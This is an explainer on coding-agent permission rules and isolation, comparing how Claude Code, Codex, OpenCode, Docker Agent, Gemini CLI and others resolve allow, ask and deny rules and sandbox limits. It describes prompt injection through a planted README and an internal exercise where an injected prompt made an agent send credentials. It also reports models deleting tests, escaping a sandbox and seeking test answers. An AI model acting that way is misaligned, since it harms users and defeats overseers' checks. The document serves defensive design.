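# Permission models for coding agents: allow, ask and deny rules compared with external isolation

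## How a coding agent acts and where it can be stopped

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by calling tools that read and edit files, run commands and fetch web pages. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two prominent examples, and both can run on a developer's own computer. The tools that let an agent repair a program also let it delete a directory or upload a password, so the makers of these products limit what it may do in two main ways. *Permission rules* determine whether the product runs an action immediately, waits for a decision or refuses the action. *Isolation* restricts the files, processes and network connections that a running program can reach, whatever command started it.

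Permission rules and external isolation act at different moments and on different information, though they can look alike to a developer because either may produce a message that an action failed. The difference is easiest to see by following one request from the keyboard to the disk.

### One request, step by step

Anthropic's developer documentation (November 2026) includes an example in which a developer types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". On the first turn, the model requests the shell command `npm test`, and the output shows three failures. On the next turn, it requests to read `auth.ts` and the matching test file. It then requests to edit `auth.ts` and run the tests again, and all three pass. The last turn contains only a short report that the bug is fixed, and the loop ends because the model has requested nothing more. The repair took five *tool calls*, each of which is a request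 by the model to use one tool with given inputs.

The model carried out none of those calls. On its own a model can only propose a shell command, as OpenAI explains in describing its hosted shell tool, and some other program has to run it. That program is the *harness*. Anthropic's glossary (November 2026) puts it this way: "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it." Each call passes through the same stages:

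1. The model writes out a request that names a tool and its inputs. For the shell tool in Codex, Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, lists a command, a working directory and a time limit among the inputs.
2. The harness decides whether to go ahead. It may compare the request with a list of rules, run a checking program or show the developer a prompt.
3. If the answer is yes, the harness acts. For a shell command it starts a process, and the operating system then grants or refuses each file that the process tries to open and each connection it tries to make.
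4. The harness adds the output to the conversation and sends the conversation back to the model, which chooses its next step.

The harness decides whether to allow a command before any process starts. For `npm test`, that decision is based only on those two words. The command runs a script defined in the project's configuration. The agent may have just edited that script, and it may start other programs, such as a compiler or a database. Once the script is running, only the operating system controls what it and those programs can do.

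When the harness denies a call, the model receives a rejection message in place of the result. According to Anthropic, it then "typically attempts a different approach" or reports that it could not proceed. A limit therefore has to cover the other ways the model might try to do the same thing, even when the model has no bad intent.

### Why the shell tool is so powerful

On an ordinary desktop system, a process runs with the rights of the user who started it. The developer starts the harness and the harness starts the command, so the command can do nearly anything the developer could do by hand. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* (November 2026) states, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." According to the company's security page (November 2026), Claude Code asks before most actions in Manual mode and prompts before its file tools leave the project folder. However, a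 shell command that the developer approves can still write anywhere the user account can.

Most tools do one thing, such as reading a file or fetching a page. The shell tool can run any program on the machine, including programs that read, edit and fetch, so removing the file-editing tool restricts an agent very little if its shell is unrestricted. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) describes a coding agent that needs the shell for its work and runs with access keys in its environment variables, a route to internal network services and write access to shared files. Every command the agent starts inherits this access, including keys the command doesn't need.

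A coding agent has what security researchers call *ambient authority*, meaning rights that a program holds because of who started it, regardless of the task. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) connects this to the "confused deputy" problem that Norm Hardy described in 1988, in which a program serves two masters and cannot keep their authority separate. For a coding agent, the two masters are the developer who installed it and whatever file, page or tool description it retrieved last.

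An agent repairing `auth.ts` needs write access to one directory and permission to run one test suite, but its session normally allows far more. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) argues that permissions should depend on the task, so that a request to fix a failing test does not also grant write access to the pipeline that builds and releases the software. This is still a design goal. According to the same review, the separation schemes and runtime checks available so far have not been tested in software repositories, where documentation is full of real commands.

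### Where harm comes from

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* sorts risks by whether they come from the model, the user, or an outside attacker. The distinction matters because some limits work against one source but not another.

A model can cause harm that nobody asked for by misreading the situation or by being overeager, such as when it deletes tests to make a failing test suite pass. Anthropic reports that Claude models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task and have searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test. It also observes that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding ways around restrictions "nobody thought to write down", so progress in models does not clearly reduce this risk. In an account of Codex's approval system, OpenAI says that training optimises the main agent to complete the user's task, which creates pressure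 to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle.

Coding agents often exceed their authorisation without breaking a written prohibition. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) describes an agent that is allowed to delete only the current user's files but proposes to delete another user's. The study's benchmark contains 143 actions that go beyond what the user authorised. Neither the request nor any tool output expressly forbade 132 of them.

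Users also cause damage through agents that are following their instructions. A careless user asks the agent to bypass a check that has become annoying, or approves a destructive command without understanding it. A malicious user explicitly asks the agent to cause damage.

Outside attackers usually use *prompt injection*, which is text in a file, page or message that steers the model into actions the user did not want. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* describes a typical sequence in which an attacker plants instructions in a project's README file. The agent reads the file as part of normal analysis and runs the commands it suggests, which send the developer's keys to the attacker's server. The attacker exploits no software flaw in this sequence, but conventional attacks on the harness itself are also possible.

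The categories can overlap. In an internal security exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher emailed a colleague a prompt with a friendly request to run it. Among ordinary setup steps, the prompt told Claude Code to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, and the agent sent the credentials 24 times. One prompt in one exercise is a small sample, but the reason for the result is general. The instruction came from the legitimate user, so checking for departures from the user's wishes would not have caught it. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment would have stopped the leak: a boundary that keeps the credentials file out of reach, and *egress control*, which limits the network destinations a process may contact.

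### Four places for a limit

To restrict the agent, a developer can write instructions for the model, set rules in the harness, add their own checking code, or have the operating system or a separate machine confine the process. Very different information is available at each of these places, even for a simple command like `npm test`.

| Where the limit sits | What it has to go on when the agent wants to run `npm test` | What it leaves open |
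|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | The conversation, including the request and earlier results | Whether the model will comply |
| Harness rules | The tool's name and the text of the command | What the test script does once it starts |
| Added code | The same call, plus anything the code looks up for itself | What the test script does once it starts |
| Operating system or machine boundary | Each file the script opens and each connection it attempts | Whether those accesses serve the request |

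Written instructions are the most expressive of these. A developer can tell the model to leave the billing code alone unless a test depends on it, which no pattern for matching commands could capture. Their weakness is enforcement. Claude Code loads such instructions from a file named `CLAUDE.md`, and Anthropic says that the model treats them as "context, not enforced configuration". According to Bolin, Codex sends the model a message describing the sandbox, the folders it may write to and when to ask for permission. Deleting that message would not change the sandbox, because the message only informs the model about the limits.

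A *permission rule* pairs a pattern for tool calls with an outcome. Under an *allow* rule, the harness runs a matching call without stopping; under an *ask* rule, it waits for a decision; under a *deny* rule, it refuses. In Claude Code's notation, `Bash(npm test *)` covers the test command with any arguments. A *permission mode*, set for the whole session, decides what happens to calls that no rule covers. Products differ on which rule applies when several match. According to Anthropic's permissions page (November 2026), the harness enforces these rules, not the model, so they apply whatever the model decides. The page also notes that a deny rule on a file covers the built-in read tool and shell commands the harness recognises, such as `cat`, but not a Python script that opens the file itself.

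The third option in the table covers two kinds of code. A *hook* is a program that the user registers to inspect a tool call before it runs. Anthropic's guide to hooks lists blocking commands among their uses. Because a hook is ordinary code, it can check things that rule syntax can't express, such as the current branch or a list of approved hosts, but it still acts before the process starts. An *extension* is code added to the harness that can change its tools or loosen or tighten its permission checks.

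The operating system can confine an agent in several ways. A *sandbox* is a set of operating-system restrictions on a process and on every process it starts. If Codex runs git, a package manager or a test runner, that program inherits the same restrictions, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox* (May 2026). A *container* has its own view of files and processes but shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system. A *virtual machine* has its own kernel, which runs under a program called a hypervisor. Anthropic uses a container for code that Claude runs on the claude.ai website, a sandbox for Claude Code and a virtual machine for Cowork, its product for general office work.

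The strength of such limits is that they apply regardless of a command's wording or the reason behind it. Credentials that never enter the sandbox cannot leak from it, whether a user, a model or an attacker caused the command to run. The drawback is that the operating system cannot take the developer's intent into account, so it allows sabotage as well as correct repairs inside a writable project folder.

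Sandboxes also don't cover every tool. Claude Code's sandbox applies to shell commands and their child processes, while permission rules control the built-in file tools, according to Anthropic's sandboxing page (May 2026). Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox similarly covers its own shell tool but not tools from MCP servers, which are outside programs that connect to an agent through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol. Those tools have to enforce their own limits.

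### What can it touch, and when must it ask?

According to UT Austin's teaching slides *Permissions and sandboxing*, every permission system determines what the agent can touch and when it must ask. Codex has a separate setting for each. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* (June 2026) describes a *sandbox mode*, which fixes what commands can technically do, and an *approval policy*, which fixes when the agent must stop for permission. Claude Code's rules cover both at the level of tool calls, and its sandbox, which the user has to turn on, adds a firmer limit on what the agent can touch.

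Codex and Claude Code can handle the failing test very differently. With Codex's usual settings for a version-controlled project, `npm test` runs without a prompt, but it can write only inside the workspace and has no network access. If the tests need to download something, the agent has to ask. In Claude Code's Manual mode with the sandbox off, the developer sees a prompt before `npm test` runs. Once they approve it, the tests can touch whatever the developer's account can touch. Since version 2.1.283, interactive terminal sessions start by default in a different mode, where a second model reviews actions instead of the user. In either mode, the protection from review depends on how well the person or model judges the command. Codex's settings produce fewer prompts than Manual mode and restrict the tests more, though the tests can still damage files inside the workspace.

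Computer security has had a standard for judging such checks since *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report to the US Air Force on sharing one computer among users with different clearances. Anderson's panel called the check a *reference monitor*. It must run on every access, be protected from tampering by the programs it checks, and be small enough to analyse and test completely.

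A harness's rule list falls short of the requirement to run on every access. It runs on each tool call, but one call can lead to thousands of file accesses that the harness never handles. The agent could also tamper with the harness's settings, since they are stored in files and the agent can edit files. To guard against this, Codex makes its own `.codex` folder read-only to sandboxed commands, even in an otherwise writable workspace.

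Sandboxes do better because the kernel mediates the accesses themselves, but a kernel's size makes it hard to verify. Anderson faulted GCOS III, a commercial operating system, partly because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to verify, and a modern kernel is far larger. In 1972, Anderson's panel proposed two remedies, one of which was a secure control program that would give each user a separate virtual machine.

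## How a set of rules becomes one decision

Suppose a developer writes three rules for an agent's shell: ask about every command, allow git commands, and deny `git push`. Two rules match `git status` and all three match `git push`, but the harness can apply only one outcome to each call. Products choose among matching rules in different ways, so given these three rules, one harness might ask before running `git status` while another runs it without asking.

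A rule list is a sequence of permission rules. For a tool call *c*, let *M(c)* be the set of rules whose patterns match *c*. An evaluation order is a function that maps *M(c)* to one outcome. When *M(c)* is empty, a separate fallback determines the outcome. We assume for now that every pattern matches exactly the commands its author intended.

### The functions in use

According to Anthropic's permissions page (November 2026), Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match. Under this *deny-first* evaluation, the strictest matching rule applies, regardless of how specific each pattern is. For example, a deny rule on `aws *` blocks `aws s3 ls` even when an allow rule names that command in full.

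Codex combines rules in the same way but uses different names for the outcomes. OpenAI's *Rules* (May 2026) ranks "forbidden" above "prompt" and "prompt" above "allow", although an allow rule in Codex also lets the command run outside the sandbox. Kiro, a coding agent from Amazon Web Services, adds a fourth outcome, "evaluate", which has a model judge the call. Kiro's *Permissions* (November 2026) ranks "evaluate" below "allow", so it applies only to calls that no other rule settles.

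Docker Agent also picks the highest-ranked decision among the matching rules, but it uses a different ranking. Docker's *Permissions* (November 2026) gives the order as deny, then allow, then ask, which amounts to ask < allow < deny. An ask rule therefore never overrides an allow rule that matches the same call.

OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, uses *last-match* evaluation. According to OpenCode's *Permissions* (November 2026), which covers version 2, the harness reads the rules in order and applies the last one that matches, whatever its outcome. Amp, another coding agent, instead applied the first matching rule in the format described in its *Permissions Reference* (June 2026). Amp now treats that format as legacy syntax, which a plugin interprets.

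Gemini CLI, Google's terminal agent, ranks rules by priority number instead of position. According to Google's *Policy engine* (August 2026), each rule has a priority from 0 to 999. The engine divides that number by 1,000 and adds a base that depends on where the rule comes from: 1 for built-in rules, 2 for extensions, 3 for projects (whose rules did not work at the time), 4 for the user and 5 for an administrator. The matching rule with the highest total decides. Because the fraction is always below 1, no user rule can outrank an administrator's.

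| Product | Which matching rule decides | Effect of reordering the list |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Strictest: deny, ask, allow | None, except for some file-path rules |
| Codex | Strictest: forbidden, prompt, allow | None |
| Kiro | Strictest: deny, ask, allow, evaluate | None for tool calls |
| Docker Agent | Deny, then allow, then ask | None |
| OpenCode V2 | The last in the list | Can change any outcome |
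| Amp (legacy rules) | The first in the list | Can change any outcome |
| Gemini CLI | The one with the highest number | Numbers take the place of position |

Reversing a first-match list gives an equivalent last-match list, so the difference matters mainly when someone edits the rules. Amp uses the first match, and *How We Think About Permissions* describes a command that adds each new rule to the top of the list. Its example first allows every `terraform` command, then adds a rule that rejects `apply` and `destroy`. The rejection goes above the allow and takes precedence, as it would at the bottom of an OpenCode list, where the last match decides. If someone typed the same two rules into Amp's file in that order, the broad allow would be on top and the rejection would never take effect.

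### Three rules, three commands

The table below applies the opening example to `git status`, `git push` and `npm test`. Claude Code is in Manual mode with its sandbox off, Docker Agent has no safety mode selected, and the OpenCode and Amp lists keep the order ask, allow, deny. In Gemini CLI, the ask rule has priority 10, the allow rule 20 and the deny rule 30.

| Product | `git status` | `git push` | `npm test` |
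|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | ask | deny | ask |
| Docker Agent | allow | deny | ask |
| OpenCode V2 | allow | deny | ask |
| Amp (legacy rules) | ask | ask | ask |
| Gemini CLI | allow | deny | ask |

The developer presumably wanted "allow, deny, ask". Docker Agent gives that result because its ranking happens to place each narrower rule higher in this example. OpenCode and Gemini CLI give it because the developer chose a suitable order or suitable numbers. In Amp, the ask rule at the top catches every command, so neither git rule applies.

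Codex is missing from the table because its rule language cannot express the first rule. Each pattern is a non-empty list of words that a command must begin with, so no pattern matches every command. With only the two git rules, Codex allows `git status`, refuses `git push`, and handles `npm test` according to the session's approval policy and sandbox.

In Claude Code the allow rule has no effect, because the ask rule matches everything that the allow rule matches and outranks it. Deleting the ask rule fixes this in Manual mode, which already prompts for shell commands that no rule covers, apart from a built-in set of read-only ones. The two git rules alone then produce "allow, deny, ask". According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), sessions on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans start in auto mode, which uses a reviewing model. A developer on one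 of those plans who deletes the ask rule and still wants to see each command must also select Manual mode.

Turning on Claude Code's sandbox also lets sandboxed commands such as `git status` run without a prompt outside plan mode, even if an ask rule covers the whole shell tool. By default, the sandbox boundary substitutes for that rule. An ask rule with a narrower pattern, such as `Bash(git push *)`, still triggers a prompt.

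For OpenCode, the outcome depends on which of six possible orders the developer happens to write:

| Order in the list | `git status` | `git push` |
|---|---|---|
| ask, allow, deny | allow | deny |
| allow, ask, deny | ask | deny |
| ask, deny, allow | allow | allow |
| deny, ask, allow | allow | allow |
| allow, deny, ask | ask | ask |
| deny, allow, ask | ask | ask |

Only the order at the top does what the developer meant. Two of the six orders let the agent push without asking, even though the file contains a line that denies it.

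### Exceptions to a broad rule

Suppose the developer wants to deny `git push` except for a dry run, which reports what a push would send without sending it. In OpenCode, the developer can write a rule that denies `git push *`, followed by one that allows `git push --dry-run *`. Both rules match a dry run, so OpenCode applies the later one and allows it. An ordinary push matches only the first rule, so OpenCode denies it.

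Under deny-first evaluation, those two rules cannot express the exception in any order. The dry run matches the deny pattern, and the decision is the maximum over all matching rules, so adding another rule cannot lower it from deny. Docker Agent has the same limitation because it also ranks deny highest.

Under any strict ranking of outcomes, an exception works only if its outcome ranks above that of the broad rule it modifies. Allow, ask and deny give six possible pairs of a broad rule and an exception with different outcomes, and any such ranking supports exactly three of them.

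| Broad rule, then exception | Claude Code, Codex | Docker Agent | OpenCode V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow all, deny some | yes | yes | yes |
| Ask about all, deny some | yes | yes | yes |
| Allow all, ask about some | yes | no | yes |
| Ask about all, allow some | no | yes | yes |
| Deny all, ask about some | no | no | yes |
| Deny all, allow some | no | no | yes |

People who switch products are most likely to go wrong with the middle rows. "Allow git, but ask before a push" is a natural pair of rules in Claude Code. With the same pair, Docker Agent pushes without a prompt, because the allow rule on git takes precedence over the ask rule on pushes. Docker advises narrowing or removing the allow rule wherever someone should confirm the action.

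Last-match evaluation can express every policy that either ranking can, and some that neither can. A developer can reproduce a deny-first policy in OpenCode by listing all the allow rules first, then the asks, then the denials, so that the last match is also the strictest. Listing asks, then allows, then denials reproduces Docker Agent's behaviour. As the dry run shows, reordering rules under either ranking can't reproduce every last-match policy. TanStack, a family of open-source programming libraries, uses deny-first semantics for its own agent policies. Its adapters translate one policy into the native permissions of several harnesses, including Claude Code and xAI's Grok Build.

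Deny-first products can support some exceptions by putting them in a rule's matching patterns. In Kiro, a rule can carry an `exclude` list of patterns that must not match. A denial of `git push*` that excludes `git push --dry-run*` never matches the dry run, so Kiro can still safely apply the strictest result among the rules that do match.

Claude Code has no such field for shell commands, but a developer can get a similar effect from the fallback. In `dontAsk` mode, the harness blocks any call that would otherwise raise a prompt. If the developer allows the dry run and writes no rule for other pushes, Claude Code permits the dry run and blocks the other pushes. It also blocks everything else the developer forgot to list, apart from calls that never needed approval. A leftover ask rule does more harm in this mode. With the original three rules, Claude Code blocks `git status` because the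 command matches the ask rule and would otherwise raise a prompt.

### What an edit to the list can change

A deny-first list applies the strictest decision among the rules that match a call, so reordering the list changes no decision. Adding a rule can only enlarge *M(c)*, the set of matching rules, so if some rule already matches a call, the new rule can make the outcome stricter but never looser. An added denial applies to every call it matches, and no allow rule added later can cancel it. Loosening the policy requires removing or narrowing an existing rule, or adding a rule for calls that previously went to the fallback.

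Adding a deny rule never permits anything under last-match evaluation either. If the rule is the last match for a call, the call is denied; otherwise, the outcome doesn't change. But a matching rule further down the list can override the denial, whether that rule is already there or is added later. For example, a final rule that allows every command cancels all the shell denials above it.

A rule is *shadowed* when it matches calls but never decides one. Under deny-first evaluation, an allow rule is shadowed when ask or deny rules cover everything it matches, and the usual symptom is an unwanted prompt. Under last-match evaluation, later rules can shadow a deny rule, and the user gets no sign of this until the agent does what the rule was meant to stop. An unwanted prompt is the better failure for someone who relies on rules to prevent damage.

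A reviewer also has to check different things under the two orders. To confirm that Claude Code blocks `git push`, a reviewer only needs to find one matching deny rule. In OpenCode, the reviewer must also check that no later rule matches. Confirming that a command will run without a prompt is harder under deny-first evaluation, because a single matching ask or deny rule in any settings file is enough to prevent it. Finding that rule can be tedious, though Claude Code's `/permissions` dialog lists every rule with the file it came from. If an administrator wrote the rule, the developer may not have permission to change it.

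In either case, testing the rules is more reliable than reading them. In Codex, `codex execpolicy check` prints the strictest decision for a given command and all the rules that matched. A Codex rule can also include examples that should and shouldn't match, which the harness verifies when it loads the file. Amp's legacy test command reports the number of the rule that decided the call.

#### Claude Code's order-dependent exceptions

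Claude Code departs from pure deny-first evaluation in one place. In its deny and ask lists for files, a pattern that starts with `!` removes paths from the rules listed before it. If a deny list has `Read(*.env)` first and `Read(!sample.env)` second, the harness blocks reads of every `.env` file except `sample.env`. In the opposite order, the exception removes nothing, so the harness blocks `sample.env` too.

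These patterns break both of the properties above, because order matters and adding a line to the deny list can make a file readable. Anthropic limits the risk by applying each exception only to rules from the same source, so a project's settings cannot restore access to a file that an administrator or the user has denied. An exception also cannot restore access to a file inside a directory that another rule blocks as a whole, so `Read(!secrets/public/**)` has no effect if the list contains `Read(secrets/**)`. Exceptions also do not affect rules anchored to the home directory or to an absolute path.

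### Claude Code's full sequence

The rule list is only part of how Claude Code decides whether to allow a tool call. Anthropic's documentation (November 2026) for the Agent SDK, a library for building programs on the same harness, describes six steps, each of which can decide the call or pass it on.

1. **Hooks.** The harness runs the user's checking programs. A hook can refuse the call, but a hook that approves it does not exempt it from the deny and ask rules.
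2. **Deny rules.** A match ends the process, whatever the mode.
3. **Ask rules.** A match sends the call to whoever answers prompts. In `dontAsk` mode it becomes a refusal.
4. **Permission mode.** In `bypassPermissions` mode the harness approves almost everything that gets this far. In `acceptEdits` mode it approves file edits and some file commands inside the working directories. Manual mode passes the call on.
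5. **Allow rules.** A match approves the call. Calls that need no rule, such as reading a file in the working directory, also get their approval at this step.
6. **Callback.** The harness calls a function that the embedding program supplies, which plays the part of the terminal prompt. In `dontAsk` mode it refuses the call instead.

In `bypassPermissions` mode with the three rules from the opening example, the deny rule stops `git push` at step 2, before the mode is applied, if no hook blocks it first. `git status` reaches step 3, where the ask rule triggers a prompt even though the mode is meant to avoid prompts. If the developer deletes the ask rule, `git status` and `npm test` both pass to step 4, where the mode approves them. Anthropic notes on its permission modes page that allow rules have no effect in this mode.

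In `bypassPermissions` mode, the agent can use tools that are not on the allow list. If a program selects this mode and allows only the `Read` tool, Claude Code still approves shell commands, file writes and edits, because it reaches step 4 before it checks the allow list. To restrict the agent in this mode, the developer has to write deny rules.

The default mode applies before the allow rules and can override them. In plan mode, where the agent is supposed to explore and propose before changing anything, an edit to a source file goes to the callback even if an allow rule matches it. UT Austin's slides describe the default mode as "what happens with no matching rule", which is close but leaves out this override.

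An earlier step can also approve a call before it reaches the callback. For example, a developer may write a callback at step 6 meant to inspect every file path, then add `Read` to the allowed tools to reduce interruptions. The harness then approves nearly all reads at step 5 without running the callback. The TypeScript SDK emits a warning when an allow entry is a bare tool name or the mode is `bypassPermissions`, but not for `acceptEdits` mode, entries with a narrower pattern or allow rules in settings files. Anthropic recommends moving such checks from the callback to a hook, which runs at step 1 for every one of these calls.

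On a machine with no managed settings and no Team or Enterprise login, an installed extension of the type Anthropic calls a "mod" can approve a call that a deny rule refuses. A denial is therefore guaranteed to hold against other rules, modes and hooks, but not against code that changes the harness itself.

### Rules from several files

Rules usually come from more than one place: the developer's personal settings, a file in the project's repository and, in a company, settings that an administrator installs. The evaluation order largely determines how well these rules combine.

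For most Claude Code settings, a value from a higher-ranked source overrides one from a lower-ranked source. Anthropic's settings page (June 2026) ranks managed settings highest, followed by command-line arguments, local settings for one developer in one repository, shared project settings and user settings. Permission rules instead merge into one set, and the strictest matching rule applies regardless of which file it came from. A denial in either user or project settings therefore blocks an action that the other allows, and neither can override an administrator's denial. An administrator who wants to control what is allowed as well as what is denied can turn on `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly`, which makes managed settings the only settings source of permission rules.

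Claude Code applies the deny and ask rules in a repository's shared settings immediately, because they only add restrictions. It doesn't apply the allow rules until the user has reviewed and trusted the folder.

Implementations can still get this wrong. Anthropic's changelog for Claude Code version 2.1.74 lists a fix for a bug that let users' allow rules bypass administrators' ask rules. Until that release, Claude Code's handling of these rules was closer to Docker Agent's ranking than to the one in its own documentation.

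Docker Agent merges the user's global rules with those in an agent's configuration file. A deny rule from either source holds, but an allow rule can override an ask rule. If the user's global rules require confirmation before `git push` and the agent's file allows all git commands, the allow rule applies. Docker warns that such files may come from a web address or a public registry, so a user who wants protection from a third party's configuration has to write a deny rule.

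Kiro merges rules the most conservatively. It has several scopes, from its own hard-coded rules down to the current session, and applies the strictest result regardless of scope. The two scopes with the most authority, Kiro's own and the administrator's, can contain only deny and ask rules, so neither can grant new permissions. When the main agent starts helper agents, called sub-agents, Kiro checks their calls against both the parent session's policy and their own, and applies the stricter result.

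Under last-match evaluation, the order of the configuration files determines which of their conflicting rules applies. OpenCode loads lower-priority configuration first and appends the rules of individual agents at the end, so narrower settings override broader ones. This is convenient for customisation, but it also means that a repository's rule allowing all git commands can override the user's own denial of `git push`. A custom sub-agent in OpenCode uses its own permissions, which need not be a subset of its parent's.

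Merging configuration files can also destroy the rule order that last-match evaluation depends on. OpenCode's earlier syntax stored rules as the keys of a JSON object (OpenCode's older documentation, March 2026), and the JSON specification attaches no meaning to key order. In *fix*, a code change merged into OpenCode in May, the contributor asuffield (2026) found that combining files had silently discarded the order users wrote, so broad and specific patterns from different files took effect in an unpredictable sequence. The change kept each file's rules as a separate layer, and version 2 stores rules in an array, which preserves their order. A similar bug would have been harmless in a harness that applies deny rules first.

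Gemini CLI's priority numbers avoid the problem of file order, but they let an administrator loosen a user's restrictions as well as tighten them. An administrator's allow rule, with a base of 5, overrides a user's deny rule, with a base of 4, whereas in Claude Code the user's denial would stand.

### Hard limits on top of a last-match list

OpenCode addresses the weakness of its main list with a second list, described in *Policies* (November 2026). Each statement in this list either allows or denies an action and never prompts the user. The harness applies these statements after the ordinary rules and any *saved approvals*, which are allow rules the harness creates when a user answers a prompt with "always allow". A policy can turn an allow or an ask into a denial, but it cannot grant access.

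The policy list also uses last-match evaluation, but in the reverse order of authority. Statements from the repository come first, followed by those from the user's global file, the organisation's online console and the managed settings on the machine. The broadest authority therefore takes precedence, and a repository cannot override a denial that the user has set globally.

OpenCode denies an action if the policy list denies it. Otherwise, the list of ordinary rules and saved approvals determines the result. Evaluation is therefore deny-first between the two lists and last-match within each. For example, an organisation can deny `git push *` by policy and then add an allow statement for `git push --dry-run *`. The allow statement only lifts the denial, so the agent's ordinary rules still determine whether the dry run needs a prompt. No rule in the repository can override the policy's denial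 of an ordinary push.

An organisation's allow statement also overrides denials in users' own policies, because those policies come earlier in the list. It does not affect denials in a user's ordinary permission rules.

OpenCode uses deny-first logic in two other cases. Saved approvals can remove a prompt but cannot override a configured denial, even though they are newer than the rules in the file. When one operation touches several things, such as a patch that edits three files, OpenCode finds the last matching rule for each and applies the strictest result. Codex and Claude Code similarly check each part of a shell command when they can split it. If a rule denies `git push`, for example, they block all of `git status && git push`.

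### When no rule matches

The fallback decides every call that the rules' author didn't think of, so its setting often matters more than any single rule. It also changes the effect of adding a rule. A new ask rule loosens the policy if the fallback is deny, since it turns a refusal into a question, but tightens it if the fallback is allow.

| Product | What happens to a call that no rule matches |
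|---|---|
| Claude Code | The permission mode decides: Manual prompts for most actions, auto sends them to a classifier, `dontAsk` refuses and `bypassPermissions` approves |
| Codex | The approval policy and sandbox decide |
| Docker Agent | The safety mode decides, from `strict` (always ask) to `autonomous` (always allow) |
| OpenCode V2 | Ordinary rules ask; policies allow |
| Gemini CLI | Built-in rules allow most reading tools and ask about writing and shell tools |
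| Kiro | The harness prompts |
| Amp (legacy rules) | The plugin's bundled default rules decide |
| TanStack | The developer's chosen default applies, or ask if there is none |

OpenCode asks for approval when no rule matches, but this rarely happens because every agent starts with a base rule that allows everything. Without its permissions plugin, Amp has no rule list, and Amp's *Tools* (November 2026) confirms that it runs tools without asking for approval.

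Docker Agent's safety modes sort calls into safe, destructive and unknown. In `balanced` mode, it runs safe calls and asks about the others, while `restricted` mode, which Docker intends for unattended runs, refuses the others. If the user hasn't chosen a mode, Docker Agent runs read-only tools and asks about everything else. Any mode except `strict` overrides ask rules from a configuration file, so `npm test` in the opening example runs without a prompt in `autonomous` mode despite a rule to ask about every command. The mode does not override ask rules that the user creates during a session.

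When nobody is at the terminal, Gemini CLI treats every ask as a denial, so the only outcomes are allow and deny. Claude Code does the same in `dontAsk` mode. A rule list that works on a laptop can therefore block routine commands on a build server, so the developer has to test it in the mode in which it will run.

### Firewalls and the XACML standard

Firewalls have the same problem with network packets. In iptables, a long-standing Linux firewall tool, the first rule that accepts or drops a packet is final, and each built-in list has a default policy for packets that match no rule. OpenBSD's packet filter, pf, uses the last matching rule, but an administrator can mark a rule as "quick" to make it final, so later rules cannot override a quick denial. OpenCode's ordinary rules have no such marker, but its policies, which sit outside the rule list, serve a similar purpose.

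In XACML, an access-control standard from the industry body OASIS, policy writers explicitly choose the evaluation order by naming a *combining algorithm* for each policy's rules. Under "deny-overrides", one denial outweighs any number of permits, and under "permit-overrides", one permit outweighs any number of denials. Under "first-applicable", the first rule in the list that covers the request decides the result. Different policies in one system can use different algorithms, and another algorithm combines their results. Kiro borrows the term "deny-overrides" for its own method, and OpenCode's two lists amount to a small nested policy of this type. XACML also has a separate result, "NotApplicable", for requests that no rule covers, and the program enforcing the decision determines whether to permit or refuse them. In Claude Code, permission modes determine how such requests are handled.

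XACML has no direct counterpart to an ask rule, because its rules can only permit or deny. With two outcomes, a policy only has to settle which one outranks the other. Three outcomes can be ranked in six ways, and coding agents use two of them. Claude Code ranks ask above allow, while Docker Agent ranks it below.

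## What a rule is matched against

Evaluation order determines only which of the matching rules applies. Whether a rule matches depends on which part of the tool call the harness compares it with. The harness compares rules with the text of a shell command, the path given to a file tool, or the address given to a fetch tool.

Products match rules against different parts of a tool call. The table below compares Claude Code and OpenCode V2 with Zed, a code editor with its own agent. The Zed column is based on Zed's *Tool Permissions*, which covers version 0.224.0 and later.

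| What the agent wants to do | Claude Code | OpenCode V2 | Zed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run a shell command | Text of each part of the command | Command strings that a scanner extracts | Text of each part of the command |
| Edit a file | Path | Path | Path |
| Search inside files | Path, through `Read` rules | The search expression | Not on Zed's list |
| Fetch a web page | Host name | Full URL | Full URL |
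| Use an MCP tool | Tool name | Tool name | Tool name |

Rules for searches are easy to get wrong. OpenCode compares a `grep` rule with the expression the agent is searching for, so denying `grep` on `secrets/*` doesn't stop the agent from searching that folder. Claude Code accepts a rule such as `Grep(docs/**)` but never checks searches against it, so the developer has to write `Read(docs/**)` instead. Similarly, `Write(docs/**)` has no effect on edits, which Claude Code checks against `Edit` rules.

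Claude Code's deny and ask rules can also match other inputs to a tool call. For example, `Agent(model:opus)` matches a call that starts a sub-agent and explicitly sets its model to `opus`. Allow rules can't use this form, because one acceptable input doesn't make the whole call safe.

### One command through Claude Code's checks

Suppose the agent asks to run this line:

`git status && timeout 60 npm test > logs/test.txt`

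The command line shows the repository's state, then runs the tests with a 60-second limit and saves their output to a file. Claude Code is in Manual mode with its sandbox off, and the project's settings allow `Bash(npm test *)` and `Edit(/logs/**)`. According to the matching rules on Anthropic's permissions page (November 2026), the line runs without a prompt because each part passes a different check.

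| Piece | What Claude Code compares it with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `git status` | Built-in set of read-only commands | Needs no rule |
| `timeout 60` | List of known wrappers | Claude Code ignores it |
| `npm test` | `Bash(npm test *)` | Allow |
| `> logs/test.txt` | `Edit(/logs/**)` | Allow |

Claude Code splits a command line at the shell's separators, including `&&`, `||`, `;`, the pipe and the newline, before matching it against rules. A `*` in a rule stands for any text, including spaces, so without splitting, `Bash(npm test *)` would match `npm test && git push`.

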